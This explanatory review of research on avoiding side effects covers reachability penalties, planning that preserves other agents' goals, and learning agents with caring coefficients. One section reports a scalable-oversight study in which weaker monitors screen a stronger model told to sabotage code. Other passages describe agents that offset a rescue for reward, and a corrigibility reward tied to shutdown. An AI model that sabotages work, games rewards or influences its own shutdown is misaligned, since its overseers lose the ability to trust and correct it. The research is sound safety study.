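The tests measured the average number of interferences or side effects per episode (one run of the task) at the end of training. The approximate versions use a neural network to estimate reachability because the exact calculation ran out of memory on the largest puzzle.

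| Auxiliary reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase in the way | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no filter, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, filter, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no filter, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, filter, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

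Even the approximate version of the filter almost eliminates interference, but it still causes about one side effect per episode in the largest puzzle. The zero for "return to the start" in the sushi column is less impressive than it looks, because the belt moves whatever the agent does. The agent can therefore never restore the starting state, and the bonus is always zero.

### Three baselines

A penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline makes the agent interfere for the same reason the unfiltered reward does. In the 2018 sushi tests, agents with relative reachability and this baseline took the dish off the belt, while agents with an inaction baseline left it alone. Turner and colleagues found that an agent with the starting-state version of their penalty blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person.

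Using inaction from the start as the baseline creates a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. In their example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. Had the agent never acted, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Some of their agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

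Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the vase is off the belt, the default is that it stays off, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to put it back. Because some harm is delayed, the agent also has to predict the later effects of both acting and doing nothing, and compare them.

This baseline fails in a case from the 2020 paper. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase counts as something that would happen anyway, so the agent gains nothing by closing it.

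| Baseline | Compared with | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Takes the sushi away from the person |
| Inaction from the start | The world if the agent had never acted | Puts the rescued vase back on the belt |
| Inaction for one step | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Leaves the door open |

For the future-task reward, Krakovna and colleagues chose a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start. They argue that the task reward can prevent harmful offsetting if it is given for every state in which the vase is safe, rather than once for the rescue. That seems reasonable, since specifying the task is still the designer's job. Turner defends the one-step comparison by arguing that people respond to what an agent does, and that their responses should become part of the new default. He conceded on AXRP that this comparison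 treats a person correcting the robot the same way as wind blowing through a door.

### The tall robot

A better baseline doesn't change whose abilities the penalty measures. When the tall robot moves the salt from the counter to the top shelf, the salt stays one step away for the robot. With γ = 0.9, its reachability for the robot is 0.9 before and after, so all three methods treat the move as harmless. But the short student now needs a chair, so the salt goes from one step away to five for her. Its reachability for her falls from 0.9 to 0.59, or to 0 if there is no chair.

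The penalty can also apply when the person affected has lost nothing. If the robot gives the last egg to a student who locks it in her cupboard, the robot is penalized because it can no longer make an omelette. This gives the robot a reason not to hand things over.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a similar objection with Turner. He asked why the penalty should measure the robot's loss when a broken vase seems bad because people can no longer use it. Turner answered that people can lose only so much if they can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing. In the kitchen, the student could have the robot fetch the salt. He granted that the robot's abilities are an imperfect stand-in for people's, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person. His defence works best for the robot's owner, who can give it new instructions, but a bystander may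 not have that authority. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues later tested measuring other people's abilities instead.

### Putting another person into the formula

Turner had proposed the alternative informally before the interview, in *Reframing Impact* (2019), a series of posts under the name TurnTrout. He treated impact as a change in someone's ability to get what they want, and suggested that a robot should avoid changing people's abilities too much. One post, *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, gives the example of rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach, which would be an enormous physical change but would matter to no one.

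Written as a penalty on losses, the substitution looks like this:

$$\text{penalty}(s;s') = \sum_j \sum_i w_{ij}\,\max\big(V_i^{\,j}(s') - V_i^{\,j}(s),\, 0\big)$$

$V_i^{\,j}(s)$ is the return that person $j$ can expect on goal $i$ from state $s$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight on that person and goal. For the student and the salt, the penalty is 0.9 − 0.59 = 0.31, whereas the penalty based on the robot's own abilities was 0.

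A designer can make the change in two ways. Replacing only the action set means calculating what the student could achieve with her own height, keys and permissions if she used them as well as possible. Replacing the whole value function also accounts for how she would behave. If she would never think to look on the top shelf, the salt there is worth 0 to her even with a chair in the room, and the penalty rises to 0.9.

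Both versions need information that the original methods did not. The designer has to know who might come in and what each of them can do, which Turner called hard to quantify. The value-function version also requires a prediction of each person's habits and knowledge. The robot can learn its own Q-values by trial and error, but to estimate the short student's it needs a model of her or a record of people like her. It also has to assume something about its own later conduct, because the student loses very little if the robot will stay and fetch the salt for anyone who asks, but a great deal if it is about to leave. The weights on goals, which earlier methods could draw at random or spread evenly, now have to cover several people with different aims.

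These demands are smaller when only one ability matters. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, February 2026) extends attainable utility preservation to situations the agent can only partly observe. One of its auxiliary rewards is the highest probability that anyone or anything else could switch the agent off within a set number of steps while the agent does nothing. The agent is penalized for raising or lowering that probability. This reward measures other people's power over the agent without modeling their wider goals, but it would not protect the salt.

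### Calibrated conservatism

The most recent generalisation replaces the agent's Q-values with arbitrary scores. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May, have a group of overseers score each action that a stronger AI agent is considering. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple safety check or a value function. If $q_i(s,a)$ is the score from overseer $i$ and $a_0$ is a cautious default action, the penalty is

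$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|$$

The system picks the action with the highest value of $U(s,a) - \lambda_t \Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is the stronger agent's own score. After each action it adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 if the outcome was bad and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of bad outcomes the designer will tolerate, and η is the step size. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so λ holds steady when one outcome in twenty is bad. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of bad outcomes will not exceed α, whatever situations arise. The proof assumes that the default action is always safe, that every other action gets a different score from at least one overseer, and that the system learns after each action whether the outcome was bad.

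In a test on 300 programming tasks, weaker models reviewed the work of a stronger one that was sometimes instructed to sabotage it. With a 5% target, the system accepted sabotaged work on 5.0% of tasks, compared with 55% without oversight. The share of tasks solved fell from 29% to 14.3%, little more than the 12% solved by always taking the cautious default. Performance fell less in a text-based game with ethical choices, where a 10% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 10.9% of steps and the average game reward from 54 to 49.

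This penalty measures abilities only if the designer chooses scores that measure them. If the scores are the agent's own Q-values, the penalty is attainable utility preservation without the scaling. If they are value functions for the students in the kitchen, it penalizes changes to the students' options, but the designer then needs all the information described above. The closest example in the experiments was an overseer in the text games, a language model that scored actions for respect for autonomy but did not calculate what anyone could still do. Because the formula uses absolute differences, an action that this overseer rates as much better than the default also gets a larger penalty.

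Automatic adjustment replaces the choice of λ with the choice of α. Turner told AXRP that he expected competition to push firms to allow their systems more and more impact, which they could do here by raising α. Overman and Bayati warn that a long-run rate is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. A robot that meets a 5% target can also still destroy something irreplaceable in one action out of twenty.

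## A planning robot that counts the goals others can still reach

If a tall robot puts the salt out of a short student's reach, a penalty on the robot's own lost abilities doesn't register the student's loss, because the robot can still reach the salt. Klassen and colleagues use a similar tall robot in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* to explain why they measure the abilities of other agents. For each of those agents, their method counts the goals that the agent can no longer reach by its own actions once the robot has finished.

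The method uses *classical planning*, in which a state is a list of the facts that are currently true, such as "truck at the gate" or "oil on the path". Each action requires certain facts, adds some and deletes others. A goal is a set of facts, and a plan is a sequence of actions that makes all of them true. Each action always has the same effect, and nothing changes unless an agent acts, so the starting-state baseline and the inaction baseline are the same.

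### The truck, the beaver and the raccoon

The paper's main example, the Canadian wildlife domain, is a grid with walls, a robot truck, a beaver and a raccoon. The truck's goal is to reach a factory. It leaves oil on every cell it touches, and the animals cannot enter an oily cell. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain.

If the truck drives straight to the factory, it achieves its goal, but the oil cuts the animals off from all three places. The truck can clean up to three cells, too few to remove all the oil, so its choice of cells matters. In the paper's example of a better plan, the truck cleans cells along the way so that the beaver can still get to the tree and the raccoon to the fountain, though the wood remains out of reach.

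### Lost goals and broken plans

A plan has a *goal side effect* on another agent if that agent could have reached some goal with its own actions before the plan, and cannot reach it afterwards. To score a plan, the designer lists pairs of a possible goal $G$ and an agent $i$ who might want it. Each pair has a weight $w(G,i)$, which can stand for how likely the agent is to pursue the goal next or for how important it is to keep the goal available. The score is the total weight of the pairs that the plan ruins:

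$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{(G,i) \in H} w(G,i)\cdot \mathbf{1}\left[\text{agent } i \text{ cannot reach } G \text{ from } s_\pi\right]$$

$H$ is the list of pairs, $s_\pi$ is the state after plan π, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. Klassen and colleagues call a plan *goal-preserving* if no other plan for the same task scores lower.

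A *policy side effect* is a loss of a different kind. It occurs when an agent had a particular way of reaching a goal, and that way no longer works. The policy score adds up the weights of these failures. With all weights set to 1, the two plans for the truck compare as follows:

| Truck's plan | Beaver to the tree | Beaver to the wood | Raccoon to the fountain | Goal score | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
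| Straight to the factory | Unreachable | Unreachable | Unreachable | 3 | 3 |
| With cleaning | Old route works | Unreachable | Reachable by a new route | 1 | 2 |

Every goal side effect implies a policy side effect. If the beaver can no longer reach the wood, no route to it works, including the beaver's old one. The reverse does not hold, because the raccoon has lost its old route but can still reach the fountain another way.

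A robot that minimises broken plans may make more goals impossible than necessary. Suppose a kitchen robot must either use the last egg or move the pan and the salt to new drawers. Using the egg breaks one student's plan and makes her goal impossible, so the policy score and the goal score are both 1. Moving the pan and the salt breaks the plans of two students who always go to the same drawers, but both could still cook, so the policy score is 2 and the goal score is 0. A robot that minimises the policy score therefore uses the egg.

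The policies in the paper are a little more flexible than fixed lists of actions. The planner works out from a student's plan which facts have to be true for the last step alone to succeed, then the last two steps, and so on. The policy still works if any of these sets of facts holds after the robot finishes. For example, a student may plan to take a pan off its hook, put it on the stove and fry an egg. If the robot leaves the pan on the stove, she can skip to the frying. If it leaves the pan in the sink, she can't start from any step of her plan, so the policy fails.

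### Simulating each agent in turn

To find a goal-preserving plan, the planner has to search for a good plan for the truck and work out what the animals could do after it. Klassen and colleagues do both at once by rewriting the problem so that an ordinary cost-minimising planner can solve it. They call the rewriting a *compilation*. A solution to the new problem has these steps:

1. The truck acts until it reaches the factory. Its actions cost nothing.
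2. A special "clone" action saves a copy of every fact about the world and ends the truck's turn.
3. A "reset" action restores the saved copy and gives the turn to the agent in one goal-agent pair. Only that agent's actions are now available, and they also cost nothing.
4. If the agent reaches the goal, the planner can tick off the pair for free. Otherwise, it has to pay the pair's weight to mark the goal as failed.
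5. The planner repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has dealt with every pair.

The planner may mark a goal as failed at any time, even if the animal could have reached it, but a solution with the lowest total penalty never does so unnecessarily. To keep the penalty low, the planner looks for a route to the fountain on the raccoon's behalf and chooses which cells the truck should clean in step 1 to make such routes possible. The total penalty is 3 if the truck drives straight to the factory and 1 if it cleans the right cells. Klassen and colleagues prove that the first part of any solution with the lowest total penalty is a goal-preserving plan for the truck.

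The version for policy side effects doesn't need simulated turns. Once the truck has finished, the planner only has to check whether the facts fit some final part of each animal's plan.

Because the planner doesn't count the truck's own actions, the truck would drive any distance to save a single goal. In *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025) criticise the earlier work for ignoring this trade-off. They minimise the cost of a plan plus a weight ω times the number of facts that differ between the start and the end. In one example, a truck can deliver two packages using either of two plans with the same number of actions. One plan leaves the truck in a new place and changes six facts. The other returns it to its starting place and changes four, so their planner picks the second.

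They count changed facts, but a designer could use the same sum with the goal score. If each step adds 1 to the sum and each point of the goal score adds ω, set to 5, the wildlife truck will take up to ten extra steps to reduce its goal score from 3 to 1. In choosing ω, the designer faces the familiar problem of how much of its own task the robot should sacrifice.

### What happened in the tests

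Klassen and colleagues compared four kinds of planning. Standard planning ignores side effects. Fluent-preserving planning changes as few facts as possible beyond those in the goal (a *fluent* is a fact that can change). The third kind minimises the policy score, and the fourth minimises the goal score. Besides the wildlife domain, the tests used three standard planning domains, adapted so that several agents could get in each other's way. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues describe the agents: aircraft that carry passengers, robots that paint floor tiles and cannot stand on a painted tile, and hoists that move crates around a depot.

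The table gives the number of goals that became unreachable and the number of plans that stopped working, with totals for the ten problems at the bottom.

| Problem | Goals lost: standard | Goals lost: fluent-preserving | Goals lost: goal-preserving | Plans broken: standard | Plans broken: fluent-preserving | Plans broken: policy-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
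| Aircraft A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Aircraft B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Aircraft C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Floor tiles A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Floor tiles B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Floor tiles C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Storage A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Storage B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Storage C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 6 of 27 | 4 of 27 | 1 of 27 | 40 of 52 | 33 of 52 | 11 of 52 |

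Fluent-preserving planning changed fewer facts but did not reliably protect goals. In the wildlife problem, it reduced the number of unrequested changes from 17 to 13, but all three of the animals' goals still became unreachable. In one floor-tile problem, it reduced the changes from six to two but made a goal unreachable that standard planning had left reachable.

The evidence for goal-preserving planning is thin, since standard planning made goals unreachable in only three of the ten problems. Broken plans were far more common, and the policy-preserving planner prevented most of them. Klassen and colleagues present the experiments as a proof of concept and warn that the number of side effects depends heavily on the details of each domain.

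In the wildlife row, the cleaning plan has a goal score of 1 and a policy score of 2, but the policy-preserving planner found a plan that breaks only one of the animals' plans. This plan cannot destroy more than one goal, since every lost goal breaks one of the animals' plans, and the goal-preserving result shows that at least one loss is unavoidable. It therefore matches the cleaning plan on goals and breaks fewer of the animals' plans. A planner that uses only the goal score cannot distinguish the two. A designer could fix this by minimising lost goals first and using the number of broken plans to settle ties.

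Avoiding side effects took much longer than ignoring them. These are the planning times in seconds, without the time needed to rewrite the problem:

| Problem | Standard | Fluent-preserving | Policy-preserving | Goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 0.5 | 20.2 | 6.5 | 38.0 |
| Floor tiles C | 0.5 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 97.2 |
| Storage C | 0.4 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| Storage C with extra objects | 0.4 | 163.5 | 159.3 | 53.7 |

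In the last row, every object that isn't an agent has two irrelevant duplicates. Rewriting that problem added about 50 seconds, whichever kind of side effect the planner was avoiding, compared with about one second without the duplicates. A real kitchen contains many irrelevant objects, so this delay matters more than the 38 seconds for the truck. The goal-preserving times are not strictly comparable with the others because that compilation needed a different planner.

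### Counting states instead of listed goals

The truck's planner needs a list of goals and an exact description of what each animal can do. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, dispense with the list. They train a helper to give another agent, the *leader*, as much choice as possible, without telling the helper what the leader wants. They measure the leader's choice in three ways:

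- *Discrete choice* is the number of different states that the leader can reach within $n$ steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the uncertainty, or entropy, of the leader's state $n$ steps from now, given how the leader behaves.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action. It is much easier to estimate than the other two, because the helper doesn't have to predict where the actions lead.

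Suppose a student stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room one step away, and she always goes through one of them. Looking one step ahead, her discrete choice is 4. If she uses the doors equally often, her entropic and immediate choice are both 2 bits. Now suppose she goes to the kitchen 97% of the time and into each of the other rooms 1% of the time. Her discrete choice is still 4, but the other two measures fall to about 0.24 bits, even though she can still use every door. Measures based on behaviour can therefore make a clear preference look like a lack of options. Empowerment avoids this by measuring how varied her outcomes would be if she acted to make them as varied as possible.

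The test environments included a door that the helper could open for the leader, a dead end, a foraging game, a game of tag in which the helper could protect the leader from pursuers, and an environment with resources. Franzmeyer and colleagues checked how well the leader did at its own task, which was not part of the helper's reward. The helpers performed about as well as agents explicitly trained to cooperate, and in some cases better.

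This is more direct evidence than the planning experiments provide, because it shows that a helper can be useful for a goal it doesn't know. But in these environments the leader's success depended on help, and having more choice usually meant doing better. The helper also had no task of its own, so it never had to weigh the leader's options against getting to a factory.

In one failure, the helper blocked a hallway. This can happen when a helper tries to raise the number of states a person can reach within a few steps, because a person can move in fewer directions in a narrow hallway than in an open room. The helper can raise the number by keeping the person in the room, even if what they want is at the end of the hallway.

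The truck's choice would also depend on whether it counts states or listed goals. Suppose it can clean either cells that open up 20 empty squares for the beaver or cells that open up five squares and the tree. It would choose the 20 squares if it counted states and the tree if it counted listed goals. Counting states works better if the beaver wants something the designer forgot to list, such as a sunny spot among the 20 squares.

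### When a goal is within reach

The goal score counts a goal as reachable for an agent if some sequence of that agent's own actions leads to it. This accounts for differences in strength and height, provided the designer describes each agent's actions correctly. A short student's actions might include carrying a chair and climbing on it, but not taking the salt directly from the top shelf.

The definition allows a sequence of any length. Suppose the raccoon's usual route to the fountain takes six steps and the way around the oil takes 40. Having to take the detour does not lower the goal score. The raccoon's reachability, calculated with a discount factor of 0.9, would fall from 0.53 to about 0.015. Klassen and colleagues note that a designer could also count it as a side effect when a plan makes another agent's goal more costly to achieve, but they leave this extension for future work.

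It is harder to account for what people know. Suppose the robot puts the flour in a cupboard with a four-digit lock that jams after three wrong codes. The flour counts as reachable because the student could enter the correct code, but if she doesn't know it, her chance of opening the cupboard is 3 in 10,000. A stricter test would count the flour as reachable only if she has a plan for getting it that works in every situation she cannot rule out. By that test, moving the flour to an unlocked but unfamiliar cupboard does no lasting harm if she can search all the cupboards, though it could still be a nuisance.

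In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) treat changes in what people know or believe as side effects. They extend an existing reinforcement-learning method to avoid some of these in certain cases, and describe avoiding the rest as an important open challenge.

People also differ in how well they plan. The goal score assumes that the student will find any plan the computer can find, while the policy score assumes that she will stick to her old one. Most people are somewhere in between. Klassen and colleagues also mention a stricter condition, proposed by Maayan Shvo and Sheila McIlraith, for a machine that acts to find out someone's goal. Every plan that would have achieved any of the person's possible goals must still work after the machine acts. A kitchen robot that met this condition could move very little, but it would not need to predict which plan a student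 will use or how well she can come up with a new one.

The definition also gives the least protection to people who depend on others. A goal belongs on the list only if the agent could reach it alone before the robot acted. A student with weak hands who needs a housemate to open the jam cannot make a jam sandwich alone, so the robot can throw the jam away without any penalty on her account. To avoid this, the designer would have to include the help she normally gets among her actions, which means predicting when the housemate will be home and willing to help.

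### Two omelettes from one egg

The goal score considers only the next goal that someone tries to achieve. Suppose a kitchen has two eggs, two students might each want a one-egg omelette, and a robot uses one of the eggs. The planner simulates the first student, who uses the remaining egg and succeeds. It then restores the saved copy of the kitchen, including the egg, so the second student succeeds too. The robot's score is 0, although only one student can have an omelette. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not look ahead to sequences of goals or handle the effects that other agents may have on each other. Simulating the students in turn without a reset would catch this case, but the planner would then have to consider the possible orders and combinations of goals.

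The method also assumes that the robot finishes before anyone else begins, so it does not count harm that ends with the plan, such as blocking the stove for an hour and then clearing it. Nor does it count harm that several agents cause together. For example, two delivery robots might each leave enough room in a corridor for a wheelchair, but block it when they park side by side. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) studies such joint effects. In its model, each agent knows enough to do its own task but does not know what effects the agents' combined actions will have. A separate supervising process penalises harmful combinations, and the paper's method divides each joint penalty among the agents so that they can plan separately.

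The robot does not protect goals missing from its list, and may even leave them harder to reach than if it had ignored side effects. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot may disrupt the environment further in order to preserve the goals it knows about. For instance, suppose the list includes a short student's pancakes but not another student's bread pudding. The robot could improve its score by throwing out a stale loaf to make room for flour on the low shelf, where the short student can reach it. Klassen and colleagues also point out that someone could use the same techniques to restrict other agents on purpose. In the compilation, this would mean rewarding the planner for each goal the others can no longer reach.

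## A learning agent in a shared kitchen

The planner for the wildlife truck ignores detours and needs an exact description of what every action does. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues developed a version for reinforcement learning, in which the acting agent learns by trial and error instead of relying on such a description. It measures another agent's loss by how far that agent's future return falls, so detours count. If the raccoon loses one point per step, the 40-step detour around the oil lowers its return from −6 to −40. As in the shared kitchen, the other agents follow fixed policies and start only after the acting agent has finished.

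### Adding other people's future return

The acting agent receives its ordinary reward at every step and an extra amount when it finishes:

$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases}\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal}\\[4pt] \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, F(\mathcal{V},P,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal}\end{cases}$$

A state is *terminal* when the acting agent's run is over, for instance because the robot has left the kitchen. $r_1$ is the agent's own reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$. $\mathcal{V}$ is a list of value functions that other people might have, $P$ gives the probability of each, and $F$ combines them into one number for the state the agent leaves behind.

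The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the *caring coefficients*. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, the agent cares only about its own task. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 3$, it will give up to three of its own points to gain one point for others. With $\alpha_1 = 0$, it ignores its own reward. A negative $\alpha_2$ would reward the agent for making others worse off, a misuse that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn about.

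The list of value functions can contain one function for each student, several guesses about a single student, or a mix of both. A function can also average over different starting points, such as the two doors a student might use to come in. If every function on the list belongs to the acting agent and there is no discounting, the formula can reproduce the future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues.

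### Where to leave a doll

The paper gives three definitions of $F$:

- *Expected return*, $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$, is the average of the value functions, weighted by probability.
- *Worst case*, $\min_V V(s')$, is the lowest value that any function with a positive probability assigns to the final state.
- *Losses only*, $\sum_V P(V)\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, compares the final state with the starting state $s_0$ and counts whichever is worse under each function. Making someone worse off lowers the reward, but making her better off than she was at the start earns nothing.

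Suppose five children live along a corridor, with doors at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. A doll is lying at position 8. Each child is equally likely to want it next and loses one point for every step from her door to the doll. Ignoring the robot's own effort, these are the scores for three places where it could leave the doll:

| Doll's final position | Expected return | Worst case | Losses only |
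|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **−2.4** | −8 | −6.8 |
| 5 | −3.8 | **−5** | −6.2 |
| 8 (not moved) | −5.6 | −8 | **−5.6** |

Position 2, close to most of the children, has the highest expected return. Position 5, halfway between the two outermost doors, has the best worst-case score. If the score counts only losses, the doll stays at position 8, because moving it in either direction takes it further from someone, and the benefit to other children adds nothing to the score.

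Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues ran a test of this kind with six agents, each with its own entrance to a grid. Every agent wants to play with the doll and leave the way it came in, and loses one point per step. Agent 1 goes first, with $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 10$. When its extra term used expected return, it learned to put the doll as close as possible to the majority. When the term used the worst case, it put the doll where the distance to the furthest agent was smallest. When the term counted only losses, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made agent 6 worse off. When the value functions on the list were agent 1's own, it left the doll at its own entrance. With no extra term, it took the doll with it when it left. A workshop version of the paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues), reports the same positions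 with $\alpha_2 = 5$.

The losses-only form still allows some trade-offs. In a 2021 preprint of their paper, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that the best solution may include harm together with just enough good to make up for it. For example, a robot could use a student's milk and then wash her pan, so that her total is the same as before. If each student has her own value function, the robot can't make up for one student's loss with another's gain. It can do so if the designer puts a single function for the whole household on the list.

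This form also uses the starting state as its baseline, so the robot loses reward when a housemate takes eggs. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave other baselines to future work.

### Peanuts and salt

The kitchen experiments compare three rewards. The first covers only the task. The second adds the expected-return term but computes it from the robot's own value functions, as if the robot would be doing the next student's task. The third, the considerate reward, computes that term from the next student's value functions. Both coefficients are 1, and every action reduces the reward by one point.

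In each cell of the table, the first entry is how many extra steps the robot takes compared with doing its task without regard for anyone. The second is how many extra steps the next student takes compared with starting from an untouched kitchen. "Fails" means she cannot complete her task.

| Reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0, fails | 0, fails | 0, fails | 0, 0 |
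| Robot's own abilities | 1, 0 | 1, fails | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Next student's abilities | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the extra step is closing the fridge. The robot and the student have the same abilities here, so it makes no difference whose value functions the robot uses.

In Peanut, cooking contaminates the kitchen. One step of cleaning is enough for most people, but a student with an allergy can't cook until someone has disinfected the kitchen, which takes two steps. The robot has no allergy, so when it plans as though it will do the next task itself, cleaning is enough. It skips the second step, and the student can't make dinner.

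In Salt, the next student fails if the robot doesn't put the salt back. If the tall robot uses its own value functions, it may put the salt on the top shelf, and the shorter student then needs an extra step to get it. If it uses her value function, it picks a shelf she can reach easily, which takes the robot no more effort.

Cookies shows that the expected-return term also rewards help. The robot doesn't need the oven, but it spends one step turning it on and saves the next student two steps. The losses-only form would give the robot no reason to do this, because it would get no credit for leaving the student better off than at the start.

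The second row leaves out Krakovna and colleagues' filter for goals that would have become impossible anyway, so it is not a full test of their method. But the two rewards differ only in whose abilities they measure, so Peanut and Salt are good evidence that this choice matters.

They are weaker evidence that a robot could make the choice well, because the robot knew exactly who was coming. Suppose instead that it knows only the probability $p$ that the next student has an allergy, and that she loses 100 points if she fails to cook. With $\alpha_2 = 1$, the second step of disinfecting is worthwhile if $100p$ is greater than 1, that is, if more than one student in a hundred has an allergy. A robot that plans for the worst case would disinfect if there were any chance of an allergy.

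### Too much caring

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues studied the size of the coefficient in a grid modelled on the video game Minecraft. Two agents enter one after the other, and each has to make a box and leave. Making a box requires wood, a hammer and access to a factory, which has only one key. The first agent can leave the key in one of two places or walk out with it, in which case the second agent can't make a box. The first agent can also carry extra materials to the factory for the second. An agent loses one point for each step, and the first loses another 12 if it leaves extra wood.

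The researchers trained the first agent 700 times, raising $\alpha_2$ from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01. At 0, the agent left with the key. At small positive values, it returned the key on its way out, which reduced its own reward little or not at all and helped the second agent a great deal. At larger values, it also hauled materials, which reduced its own reward much more and helped the second agent only a little, so the average reward of the two agents fell.

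This follows from the formula. Suppose the first agent loses $c$ points by doing a favour that is worth $b$ points to the second. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the first agent does the favour if $c < \alpha_2 b$, but the sum of their rewards rises only if $c < b$. If the first agent gives up 12 points by leaving wood and saves the second agent five, it starts leaving wood once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 2.4, and the pair lose seven points in total each time. With no discounting and both coefficients at 1, the agent maximises the sum of their rewards, so no other setting can produce a higher average.

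The right coefficient also depends on how many people benefit, because the expected-return form averages over the people on the list. In the doll test, a coefficient of 10 gives each agent a weight of about 1.7 if all six will eventually play with the doll, but a weight of 10 if only one will.

In the preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also let the two agents act at the same time. Nobody has to finish first, so the acting agent receives a share of the other agents' expected rewards at every step:

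$$r_{\text{sim}}(s,a,s') = \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(r_{ij})\, r^{(i)}_j(s,a,s')$$

Here $r^{(i)}_j$ is one of the reward functions that agent $i$ might have, and $P(r_{ij})$ is its probability. This version requires other people's reward functions instead of their value functions. In the test, the second agent follows a fixed routine. It takes the key if the key is there, and otherwise collects its materials and waits for the acting agent to bring the key back.

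| Caring coefficient $\alpha_2$ | Acting agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The acting agent loses one point by returning the key, and the second agent gains 90, so the acting agent starts returning it when its caring coefficient passes 1/90, or about 0.011. Above a coefficient of 1, it lets the second agent have the key first, giving up eight points so that the second agent gains eight. This changes who waits but not the total, so most of the benefit comes from caring even slightly about the second agent.

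### One person's garden and another's shortcut

A designer can also give each person a separate coefficient. In another test, agents 1, 2 and 3 all want to walk to an exit, and agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path. Each agent loses one point per step, and agent 2 loses 20 whenever someone walks through the garden. Agent 1 acts first and gives itself and agent 3 a coefficient of 1.

Agent 1 walks through the garden if it gives agent 2 a weight of 0, and goes around if the weight is 1. With a weight of 10, agent 1 loses 50 points by building a fence, and agent 3 has to take the long way as well.

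The fence keeps agent 2 from losing 20 points to agent 3's walk. At a weight of 10 this counts as 200, well above 50 plus the value of agent 3's extra steps. Without the weights, the three agents together are more than 30 points worse off. Agent 3 has also lost a route, but the reward counts this only as a few extra steps, because it measures how well people can expect to do, not how many ways they have of doing it.

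### Keeping skills usable

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also offer a version that protects abilities more directly. It represents what other people can do as *skills*, packaged behaviours that a person can start only in certain states. The set of those states is the skill's *initiation set*. A student's skill of frying an egg, for instance, might start in any state with an egg in the fridge and a pan within her reach. When the acting agent finishes in state $s'$, it receives

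$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{I} P(I)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,s' \in I\,]$$

on top of its own reward. $P(I)$ is the probability that the next skill someone tries to use has the initiation set $I$, and the bracket is 1 if the skill can start in $s'$ and 0 if it can't. With equal probabilities, the sum is the share of skills that are still usable. If the designer lists only skills that people could already use at the start, the term encourages the agent to preserve abilities without rewarding it for creating new ones.

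The test takes place in a building with a locked mail room. The acting agent must fetch a package and then leave the key in one of three places. Five other agents, A to E, can each collect a package if they can reach the key, but they do not all have access to the same rooms.

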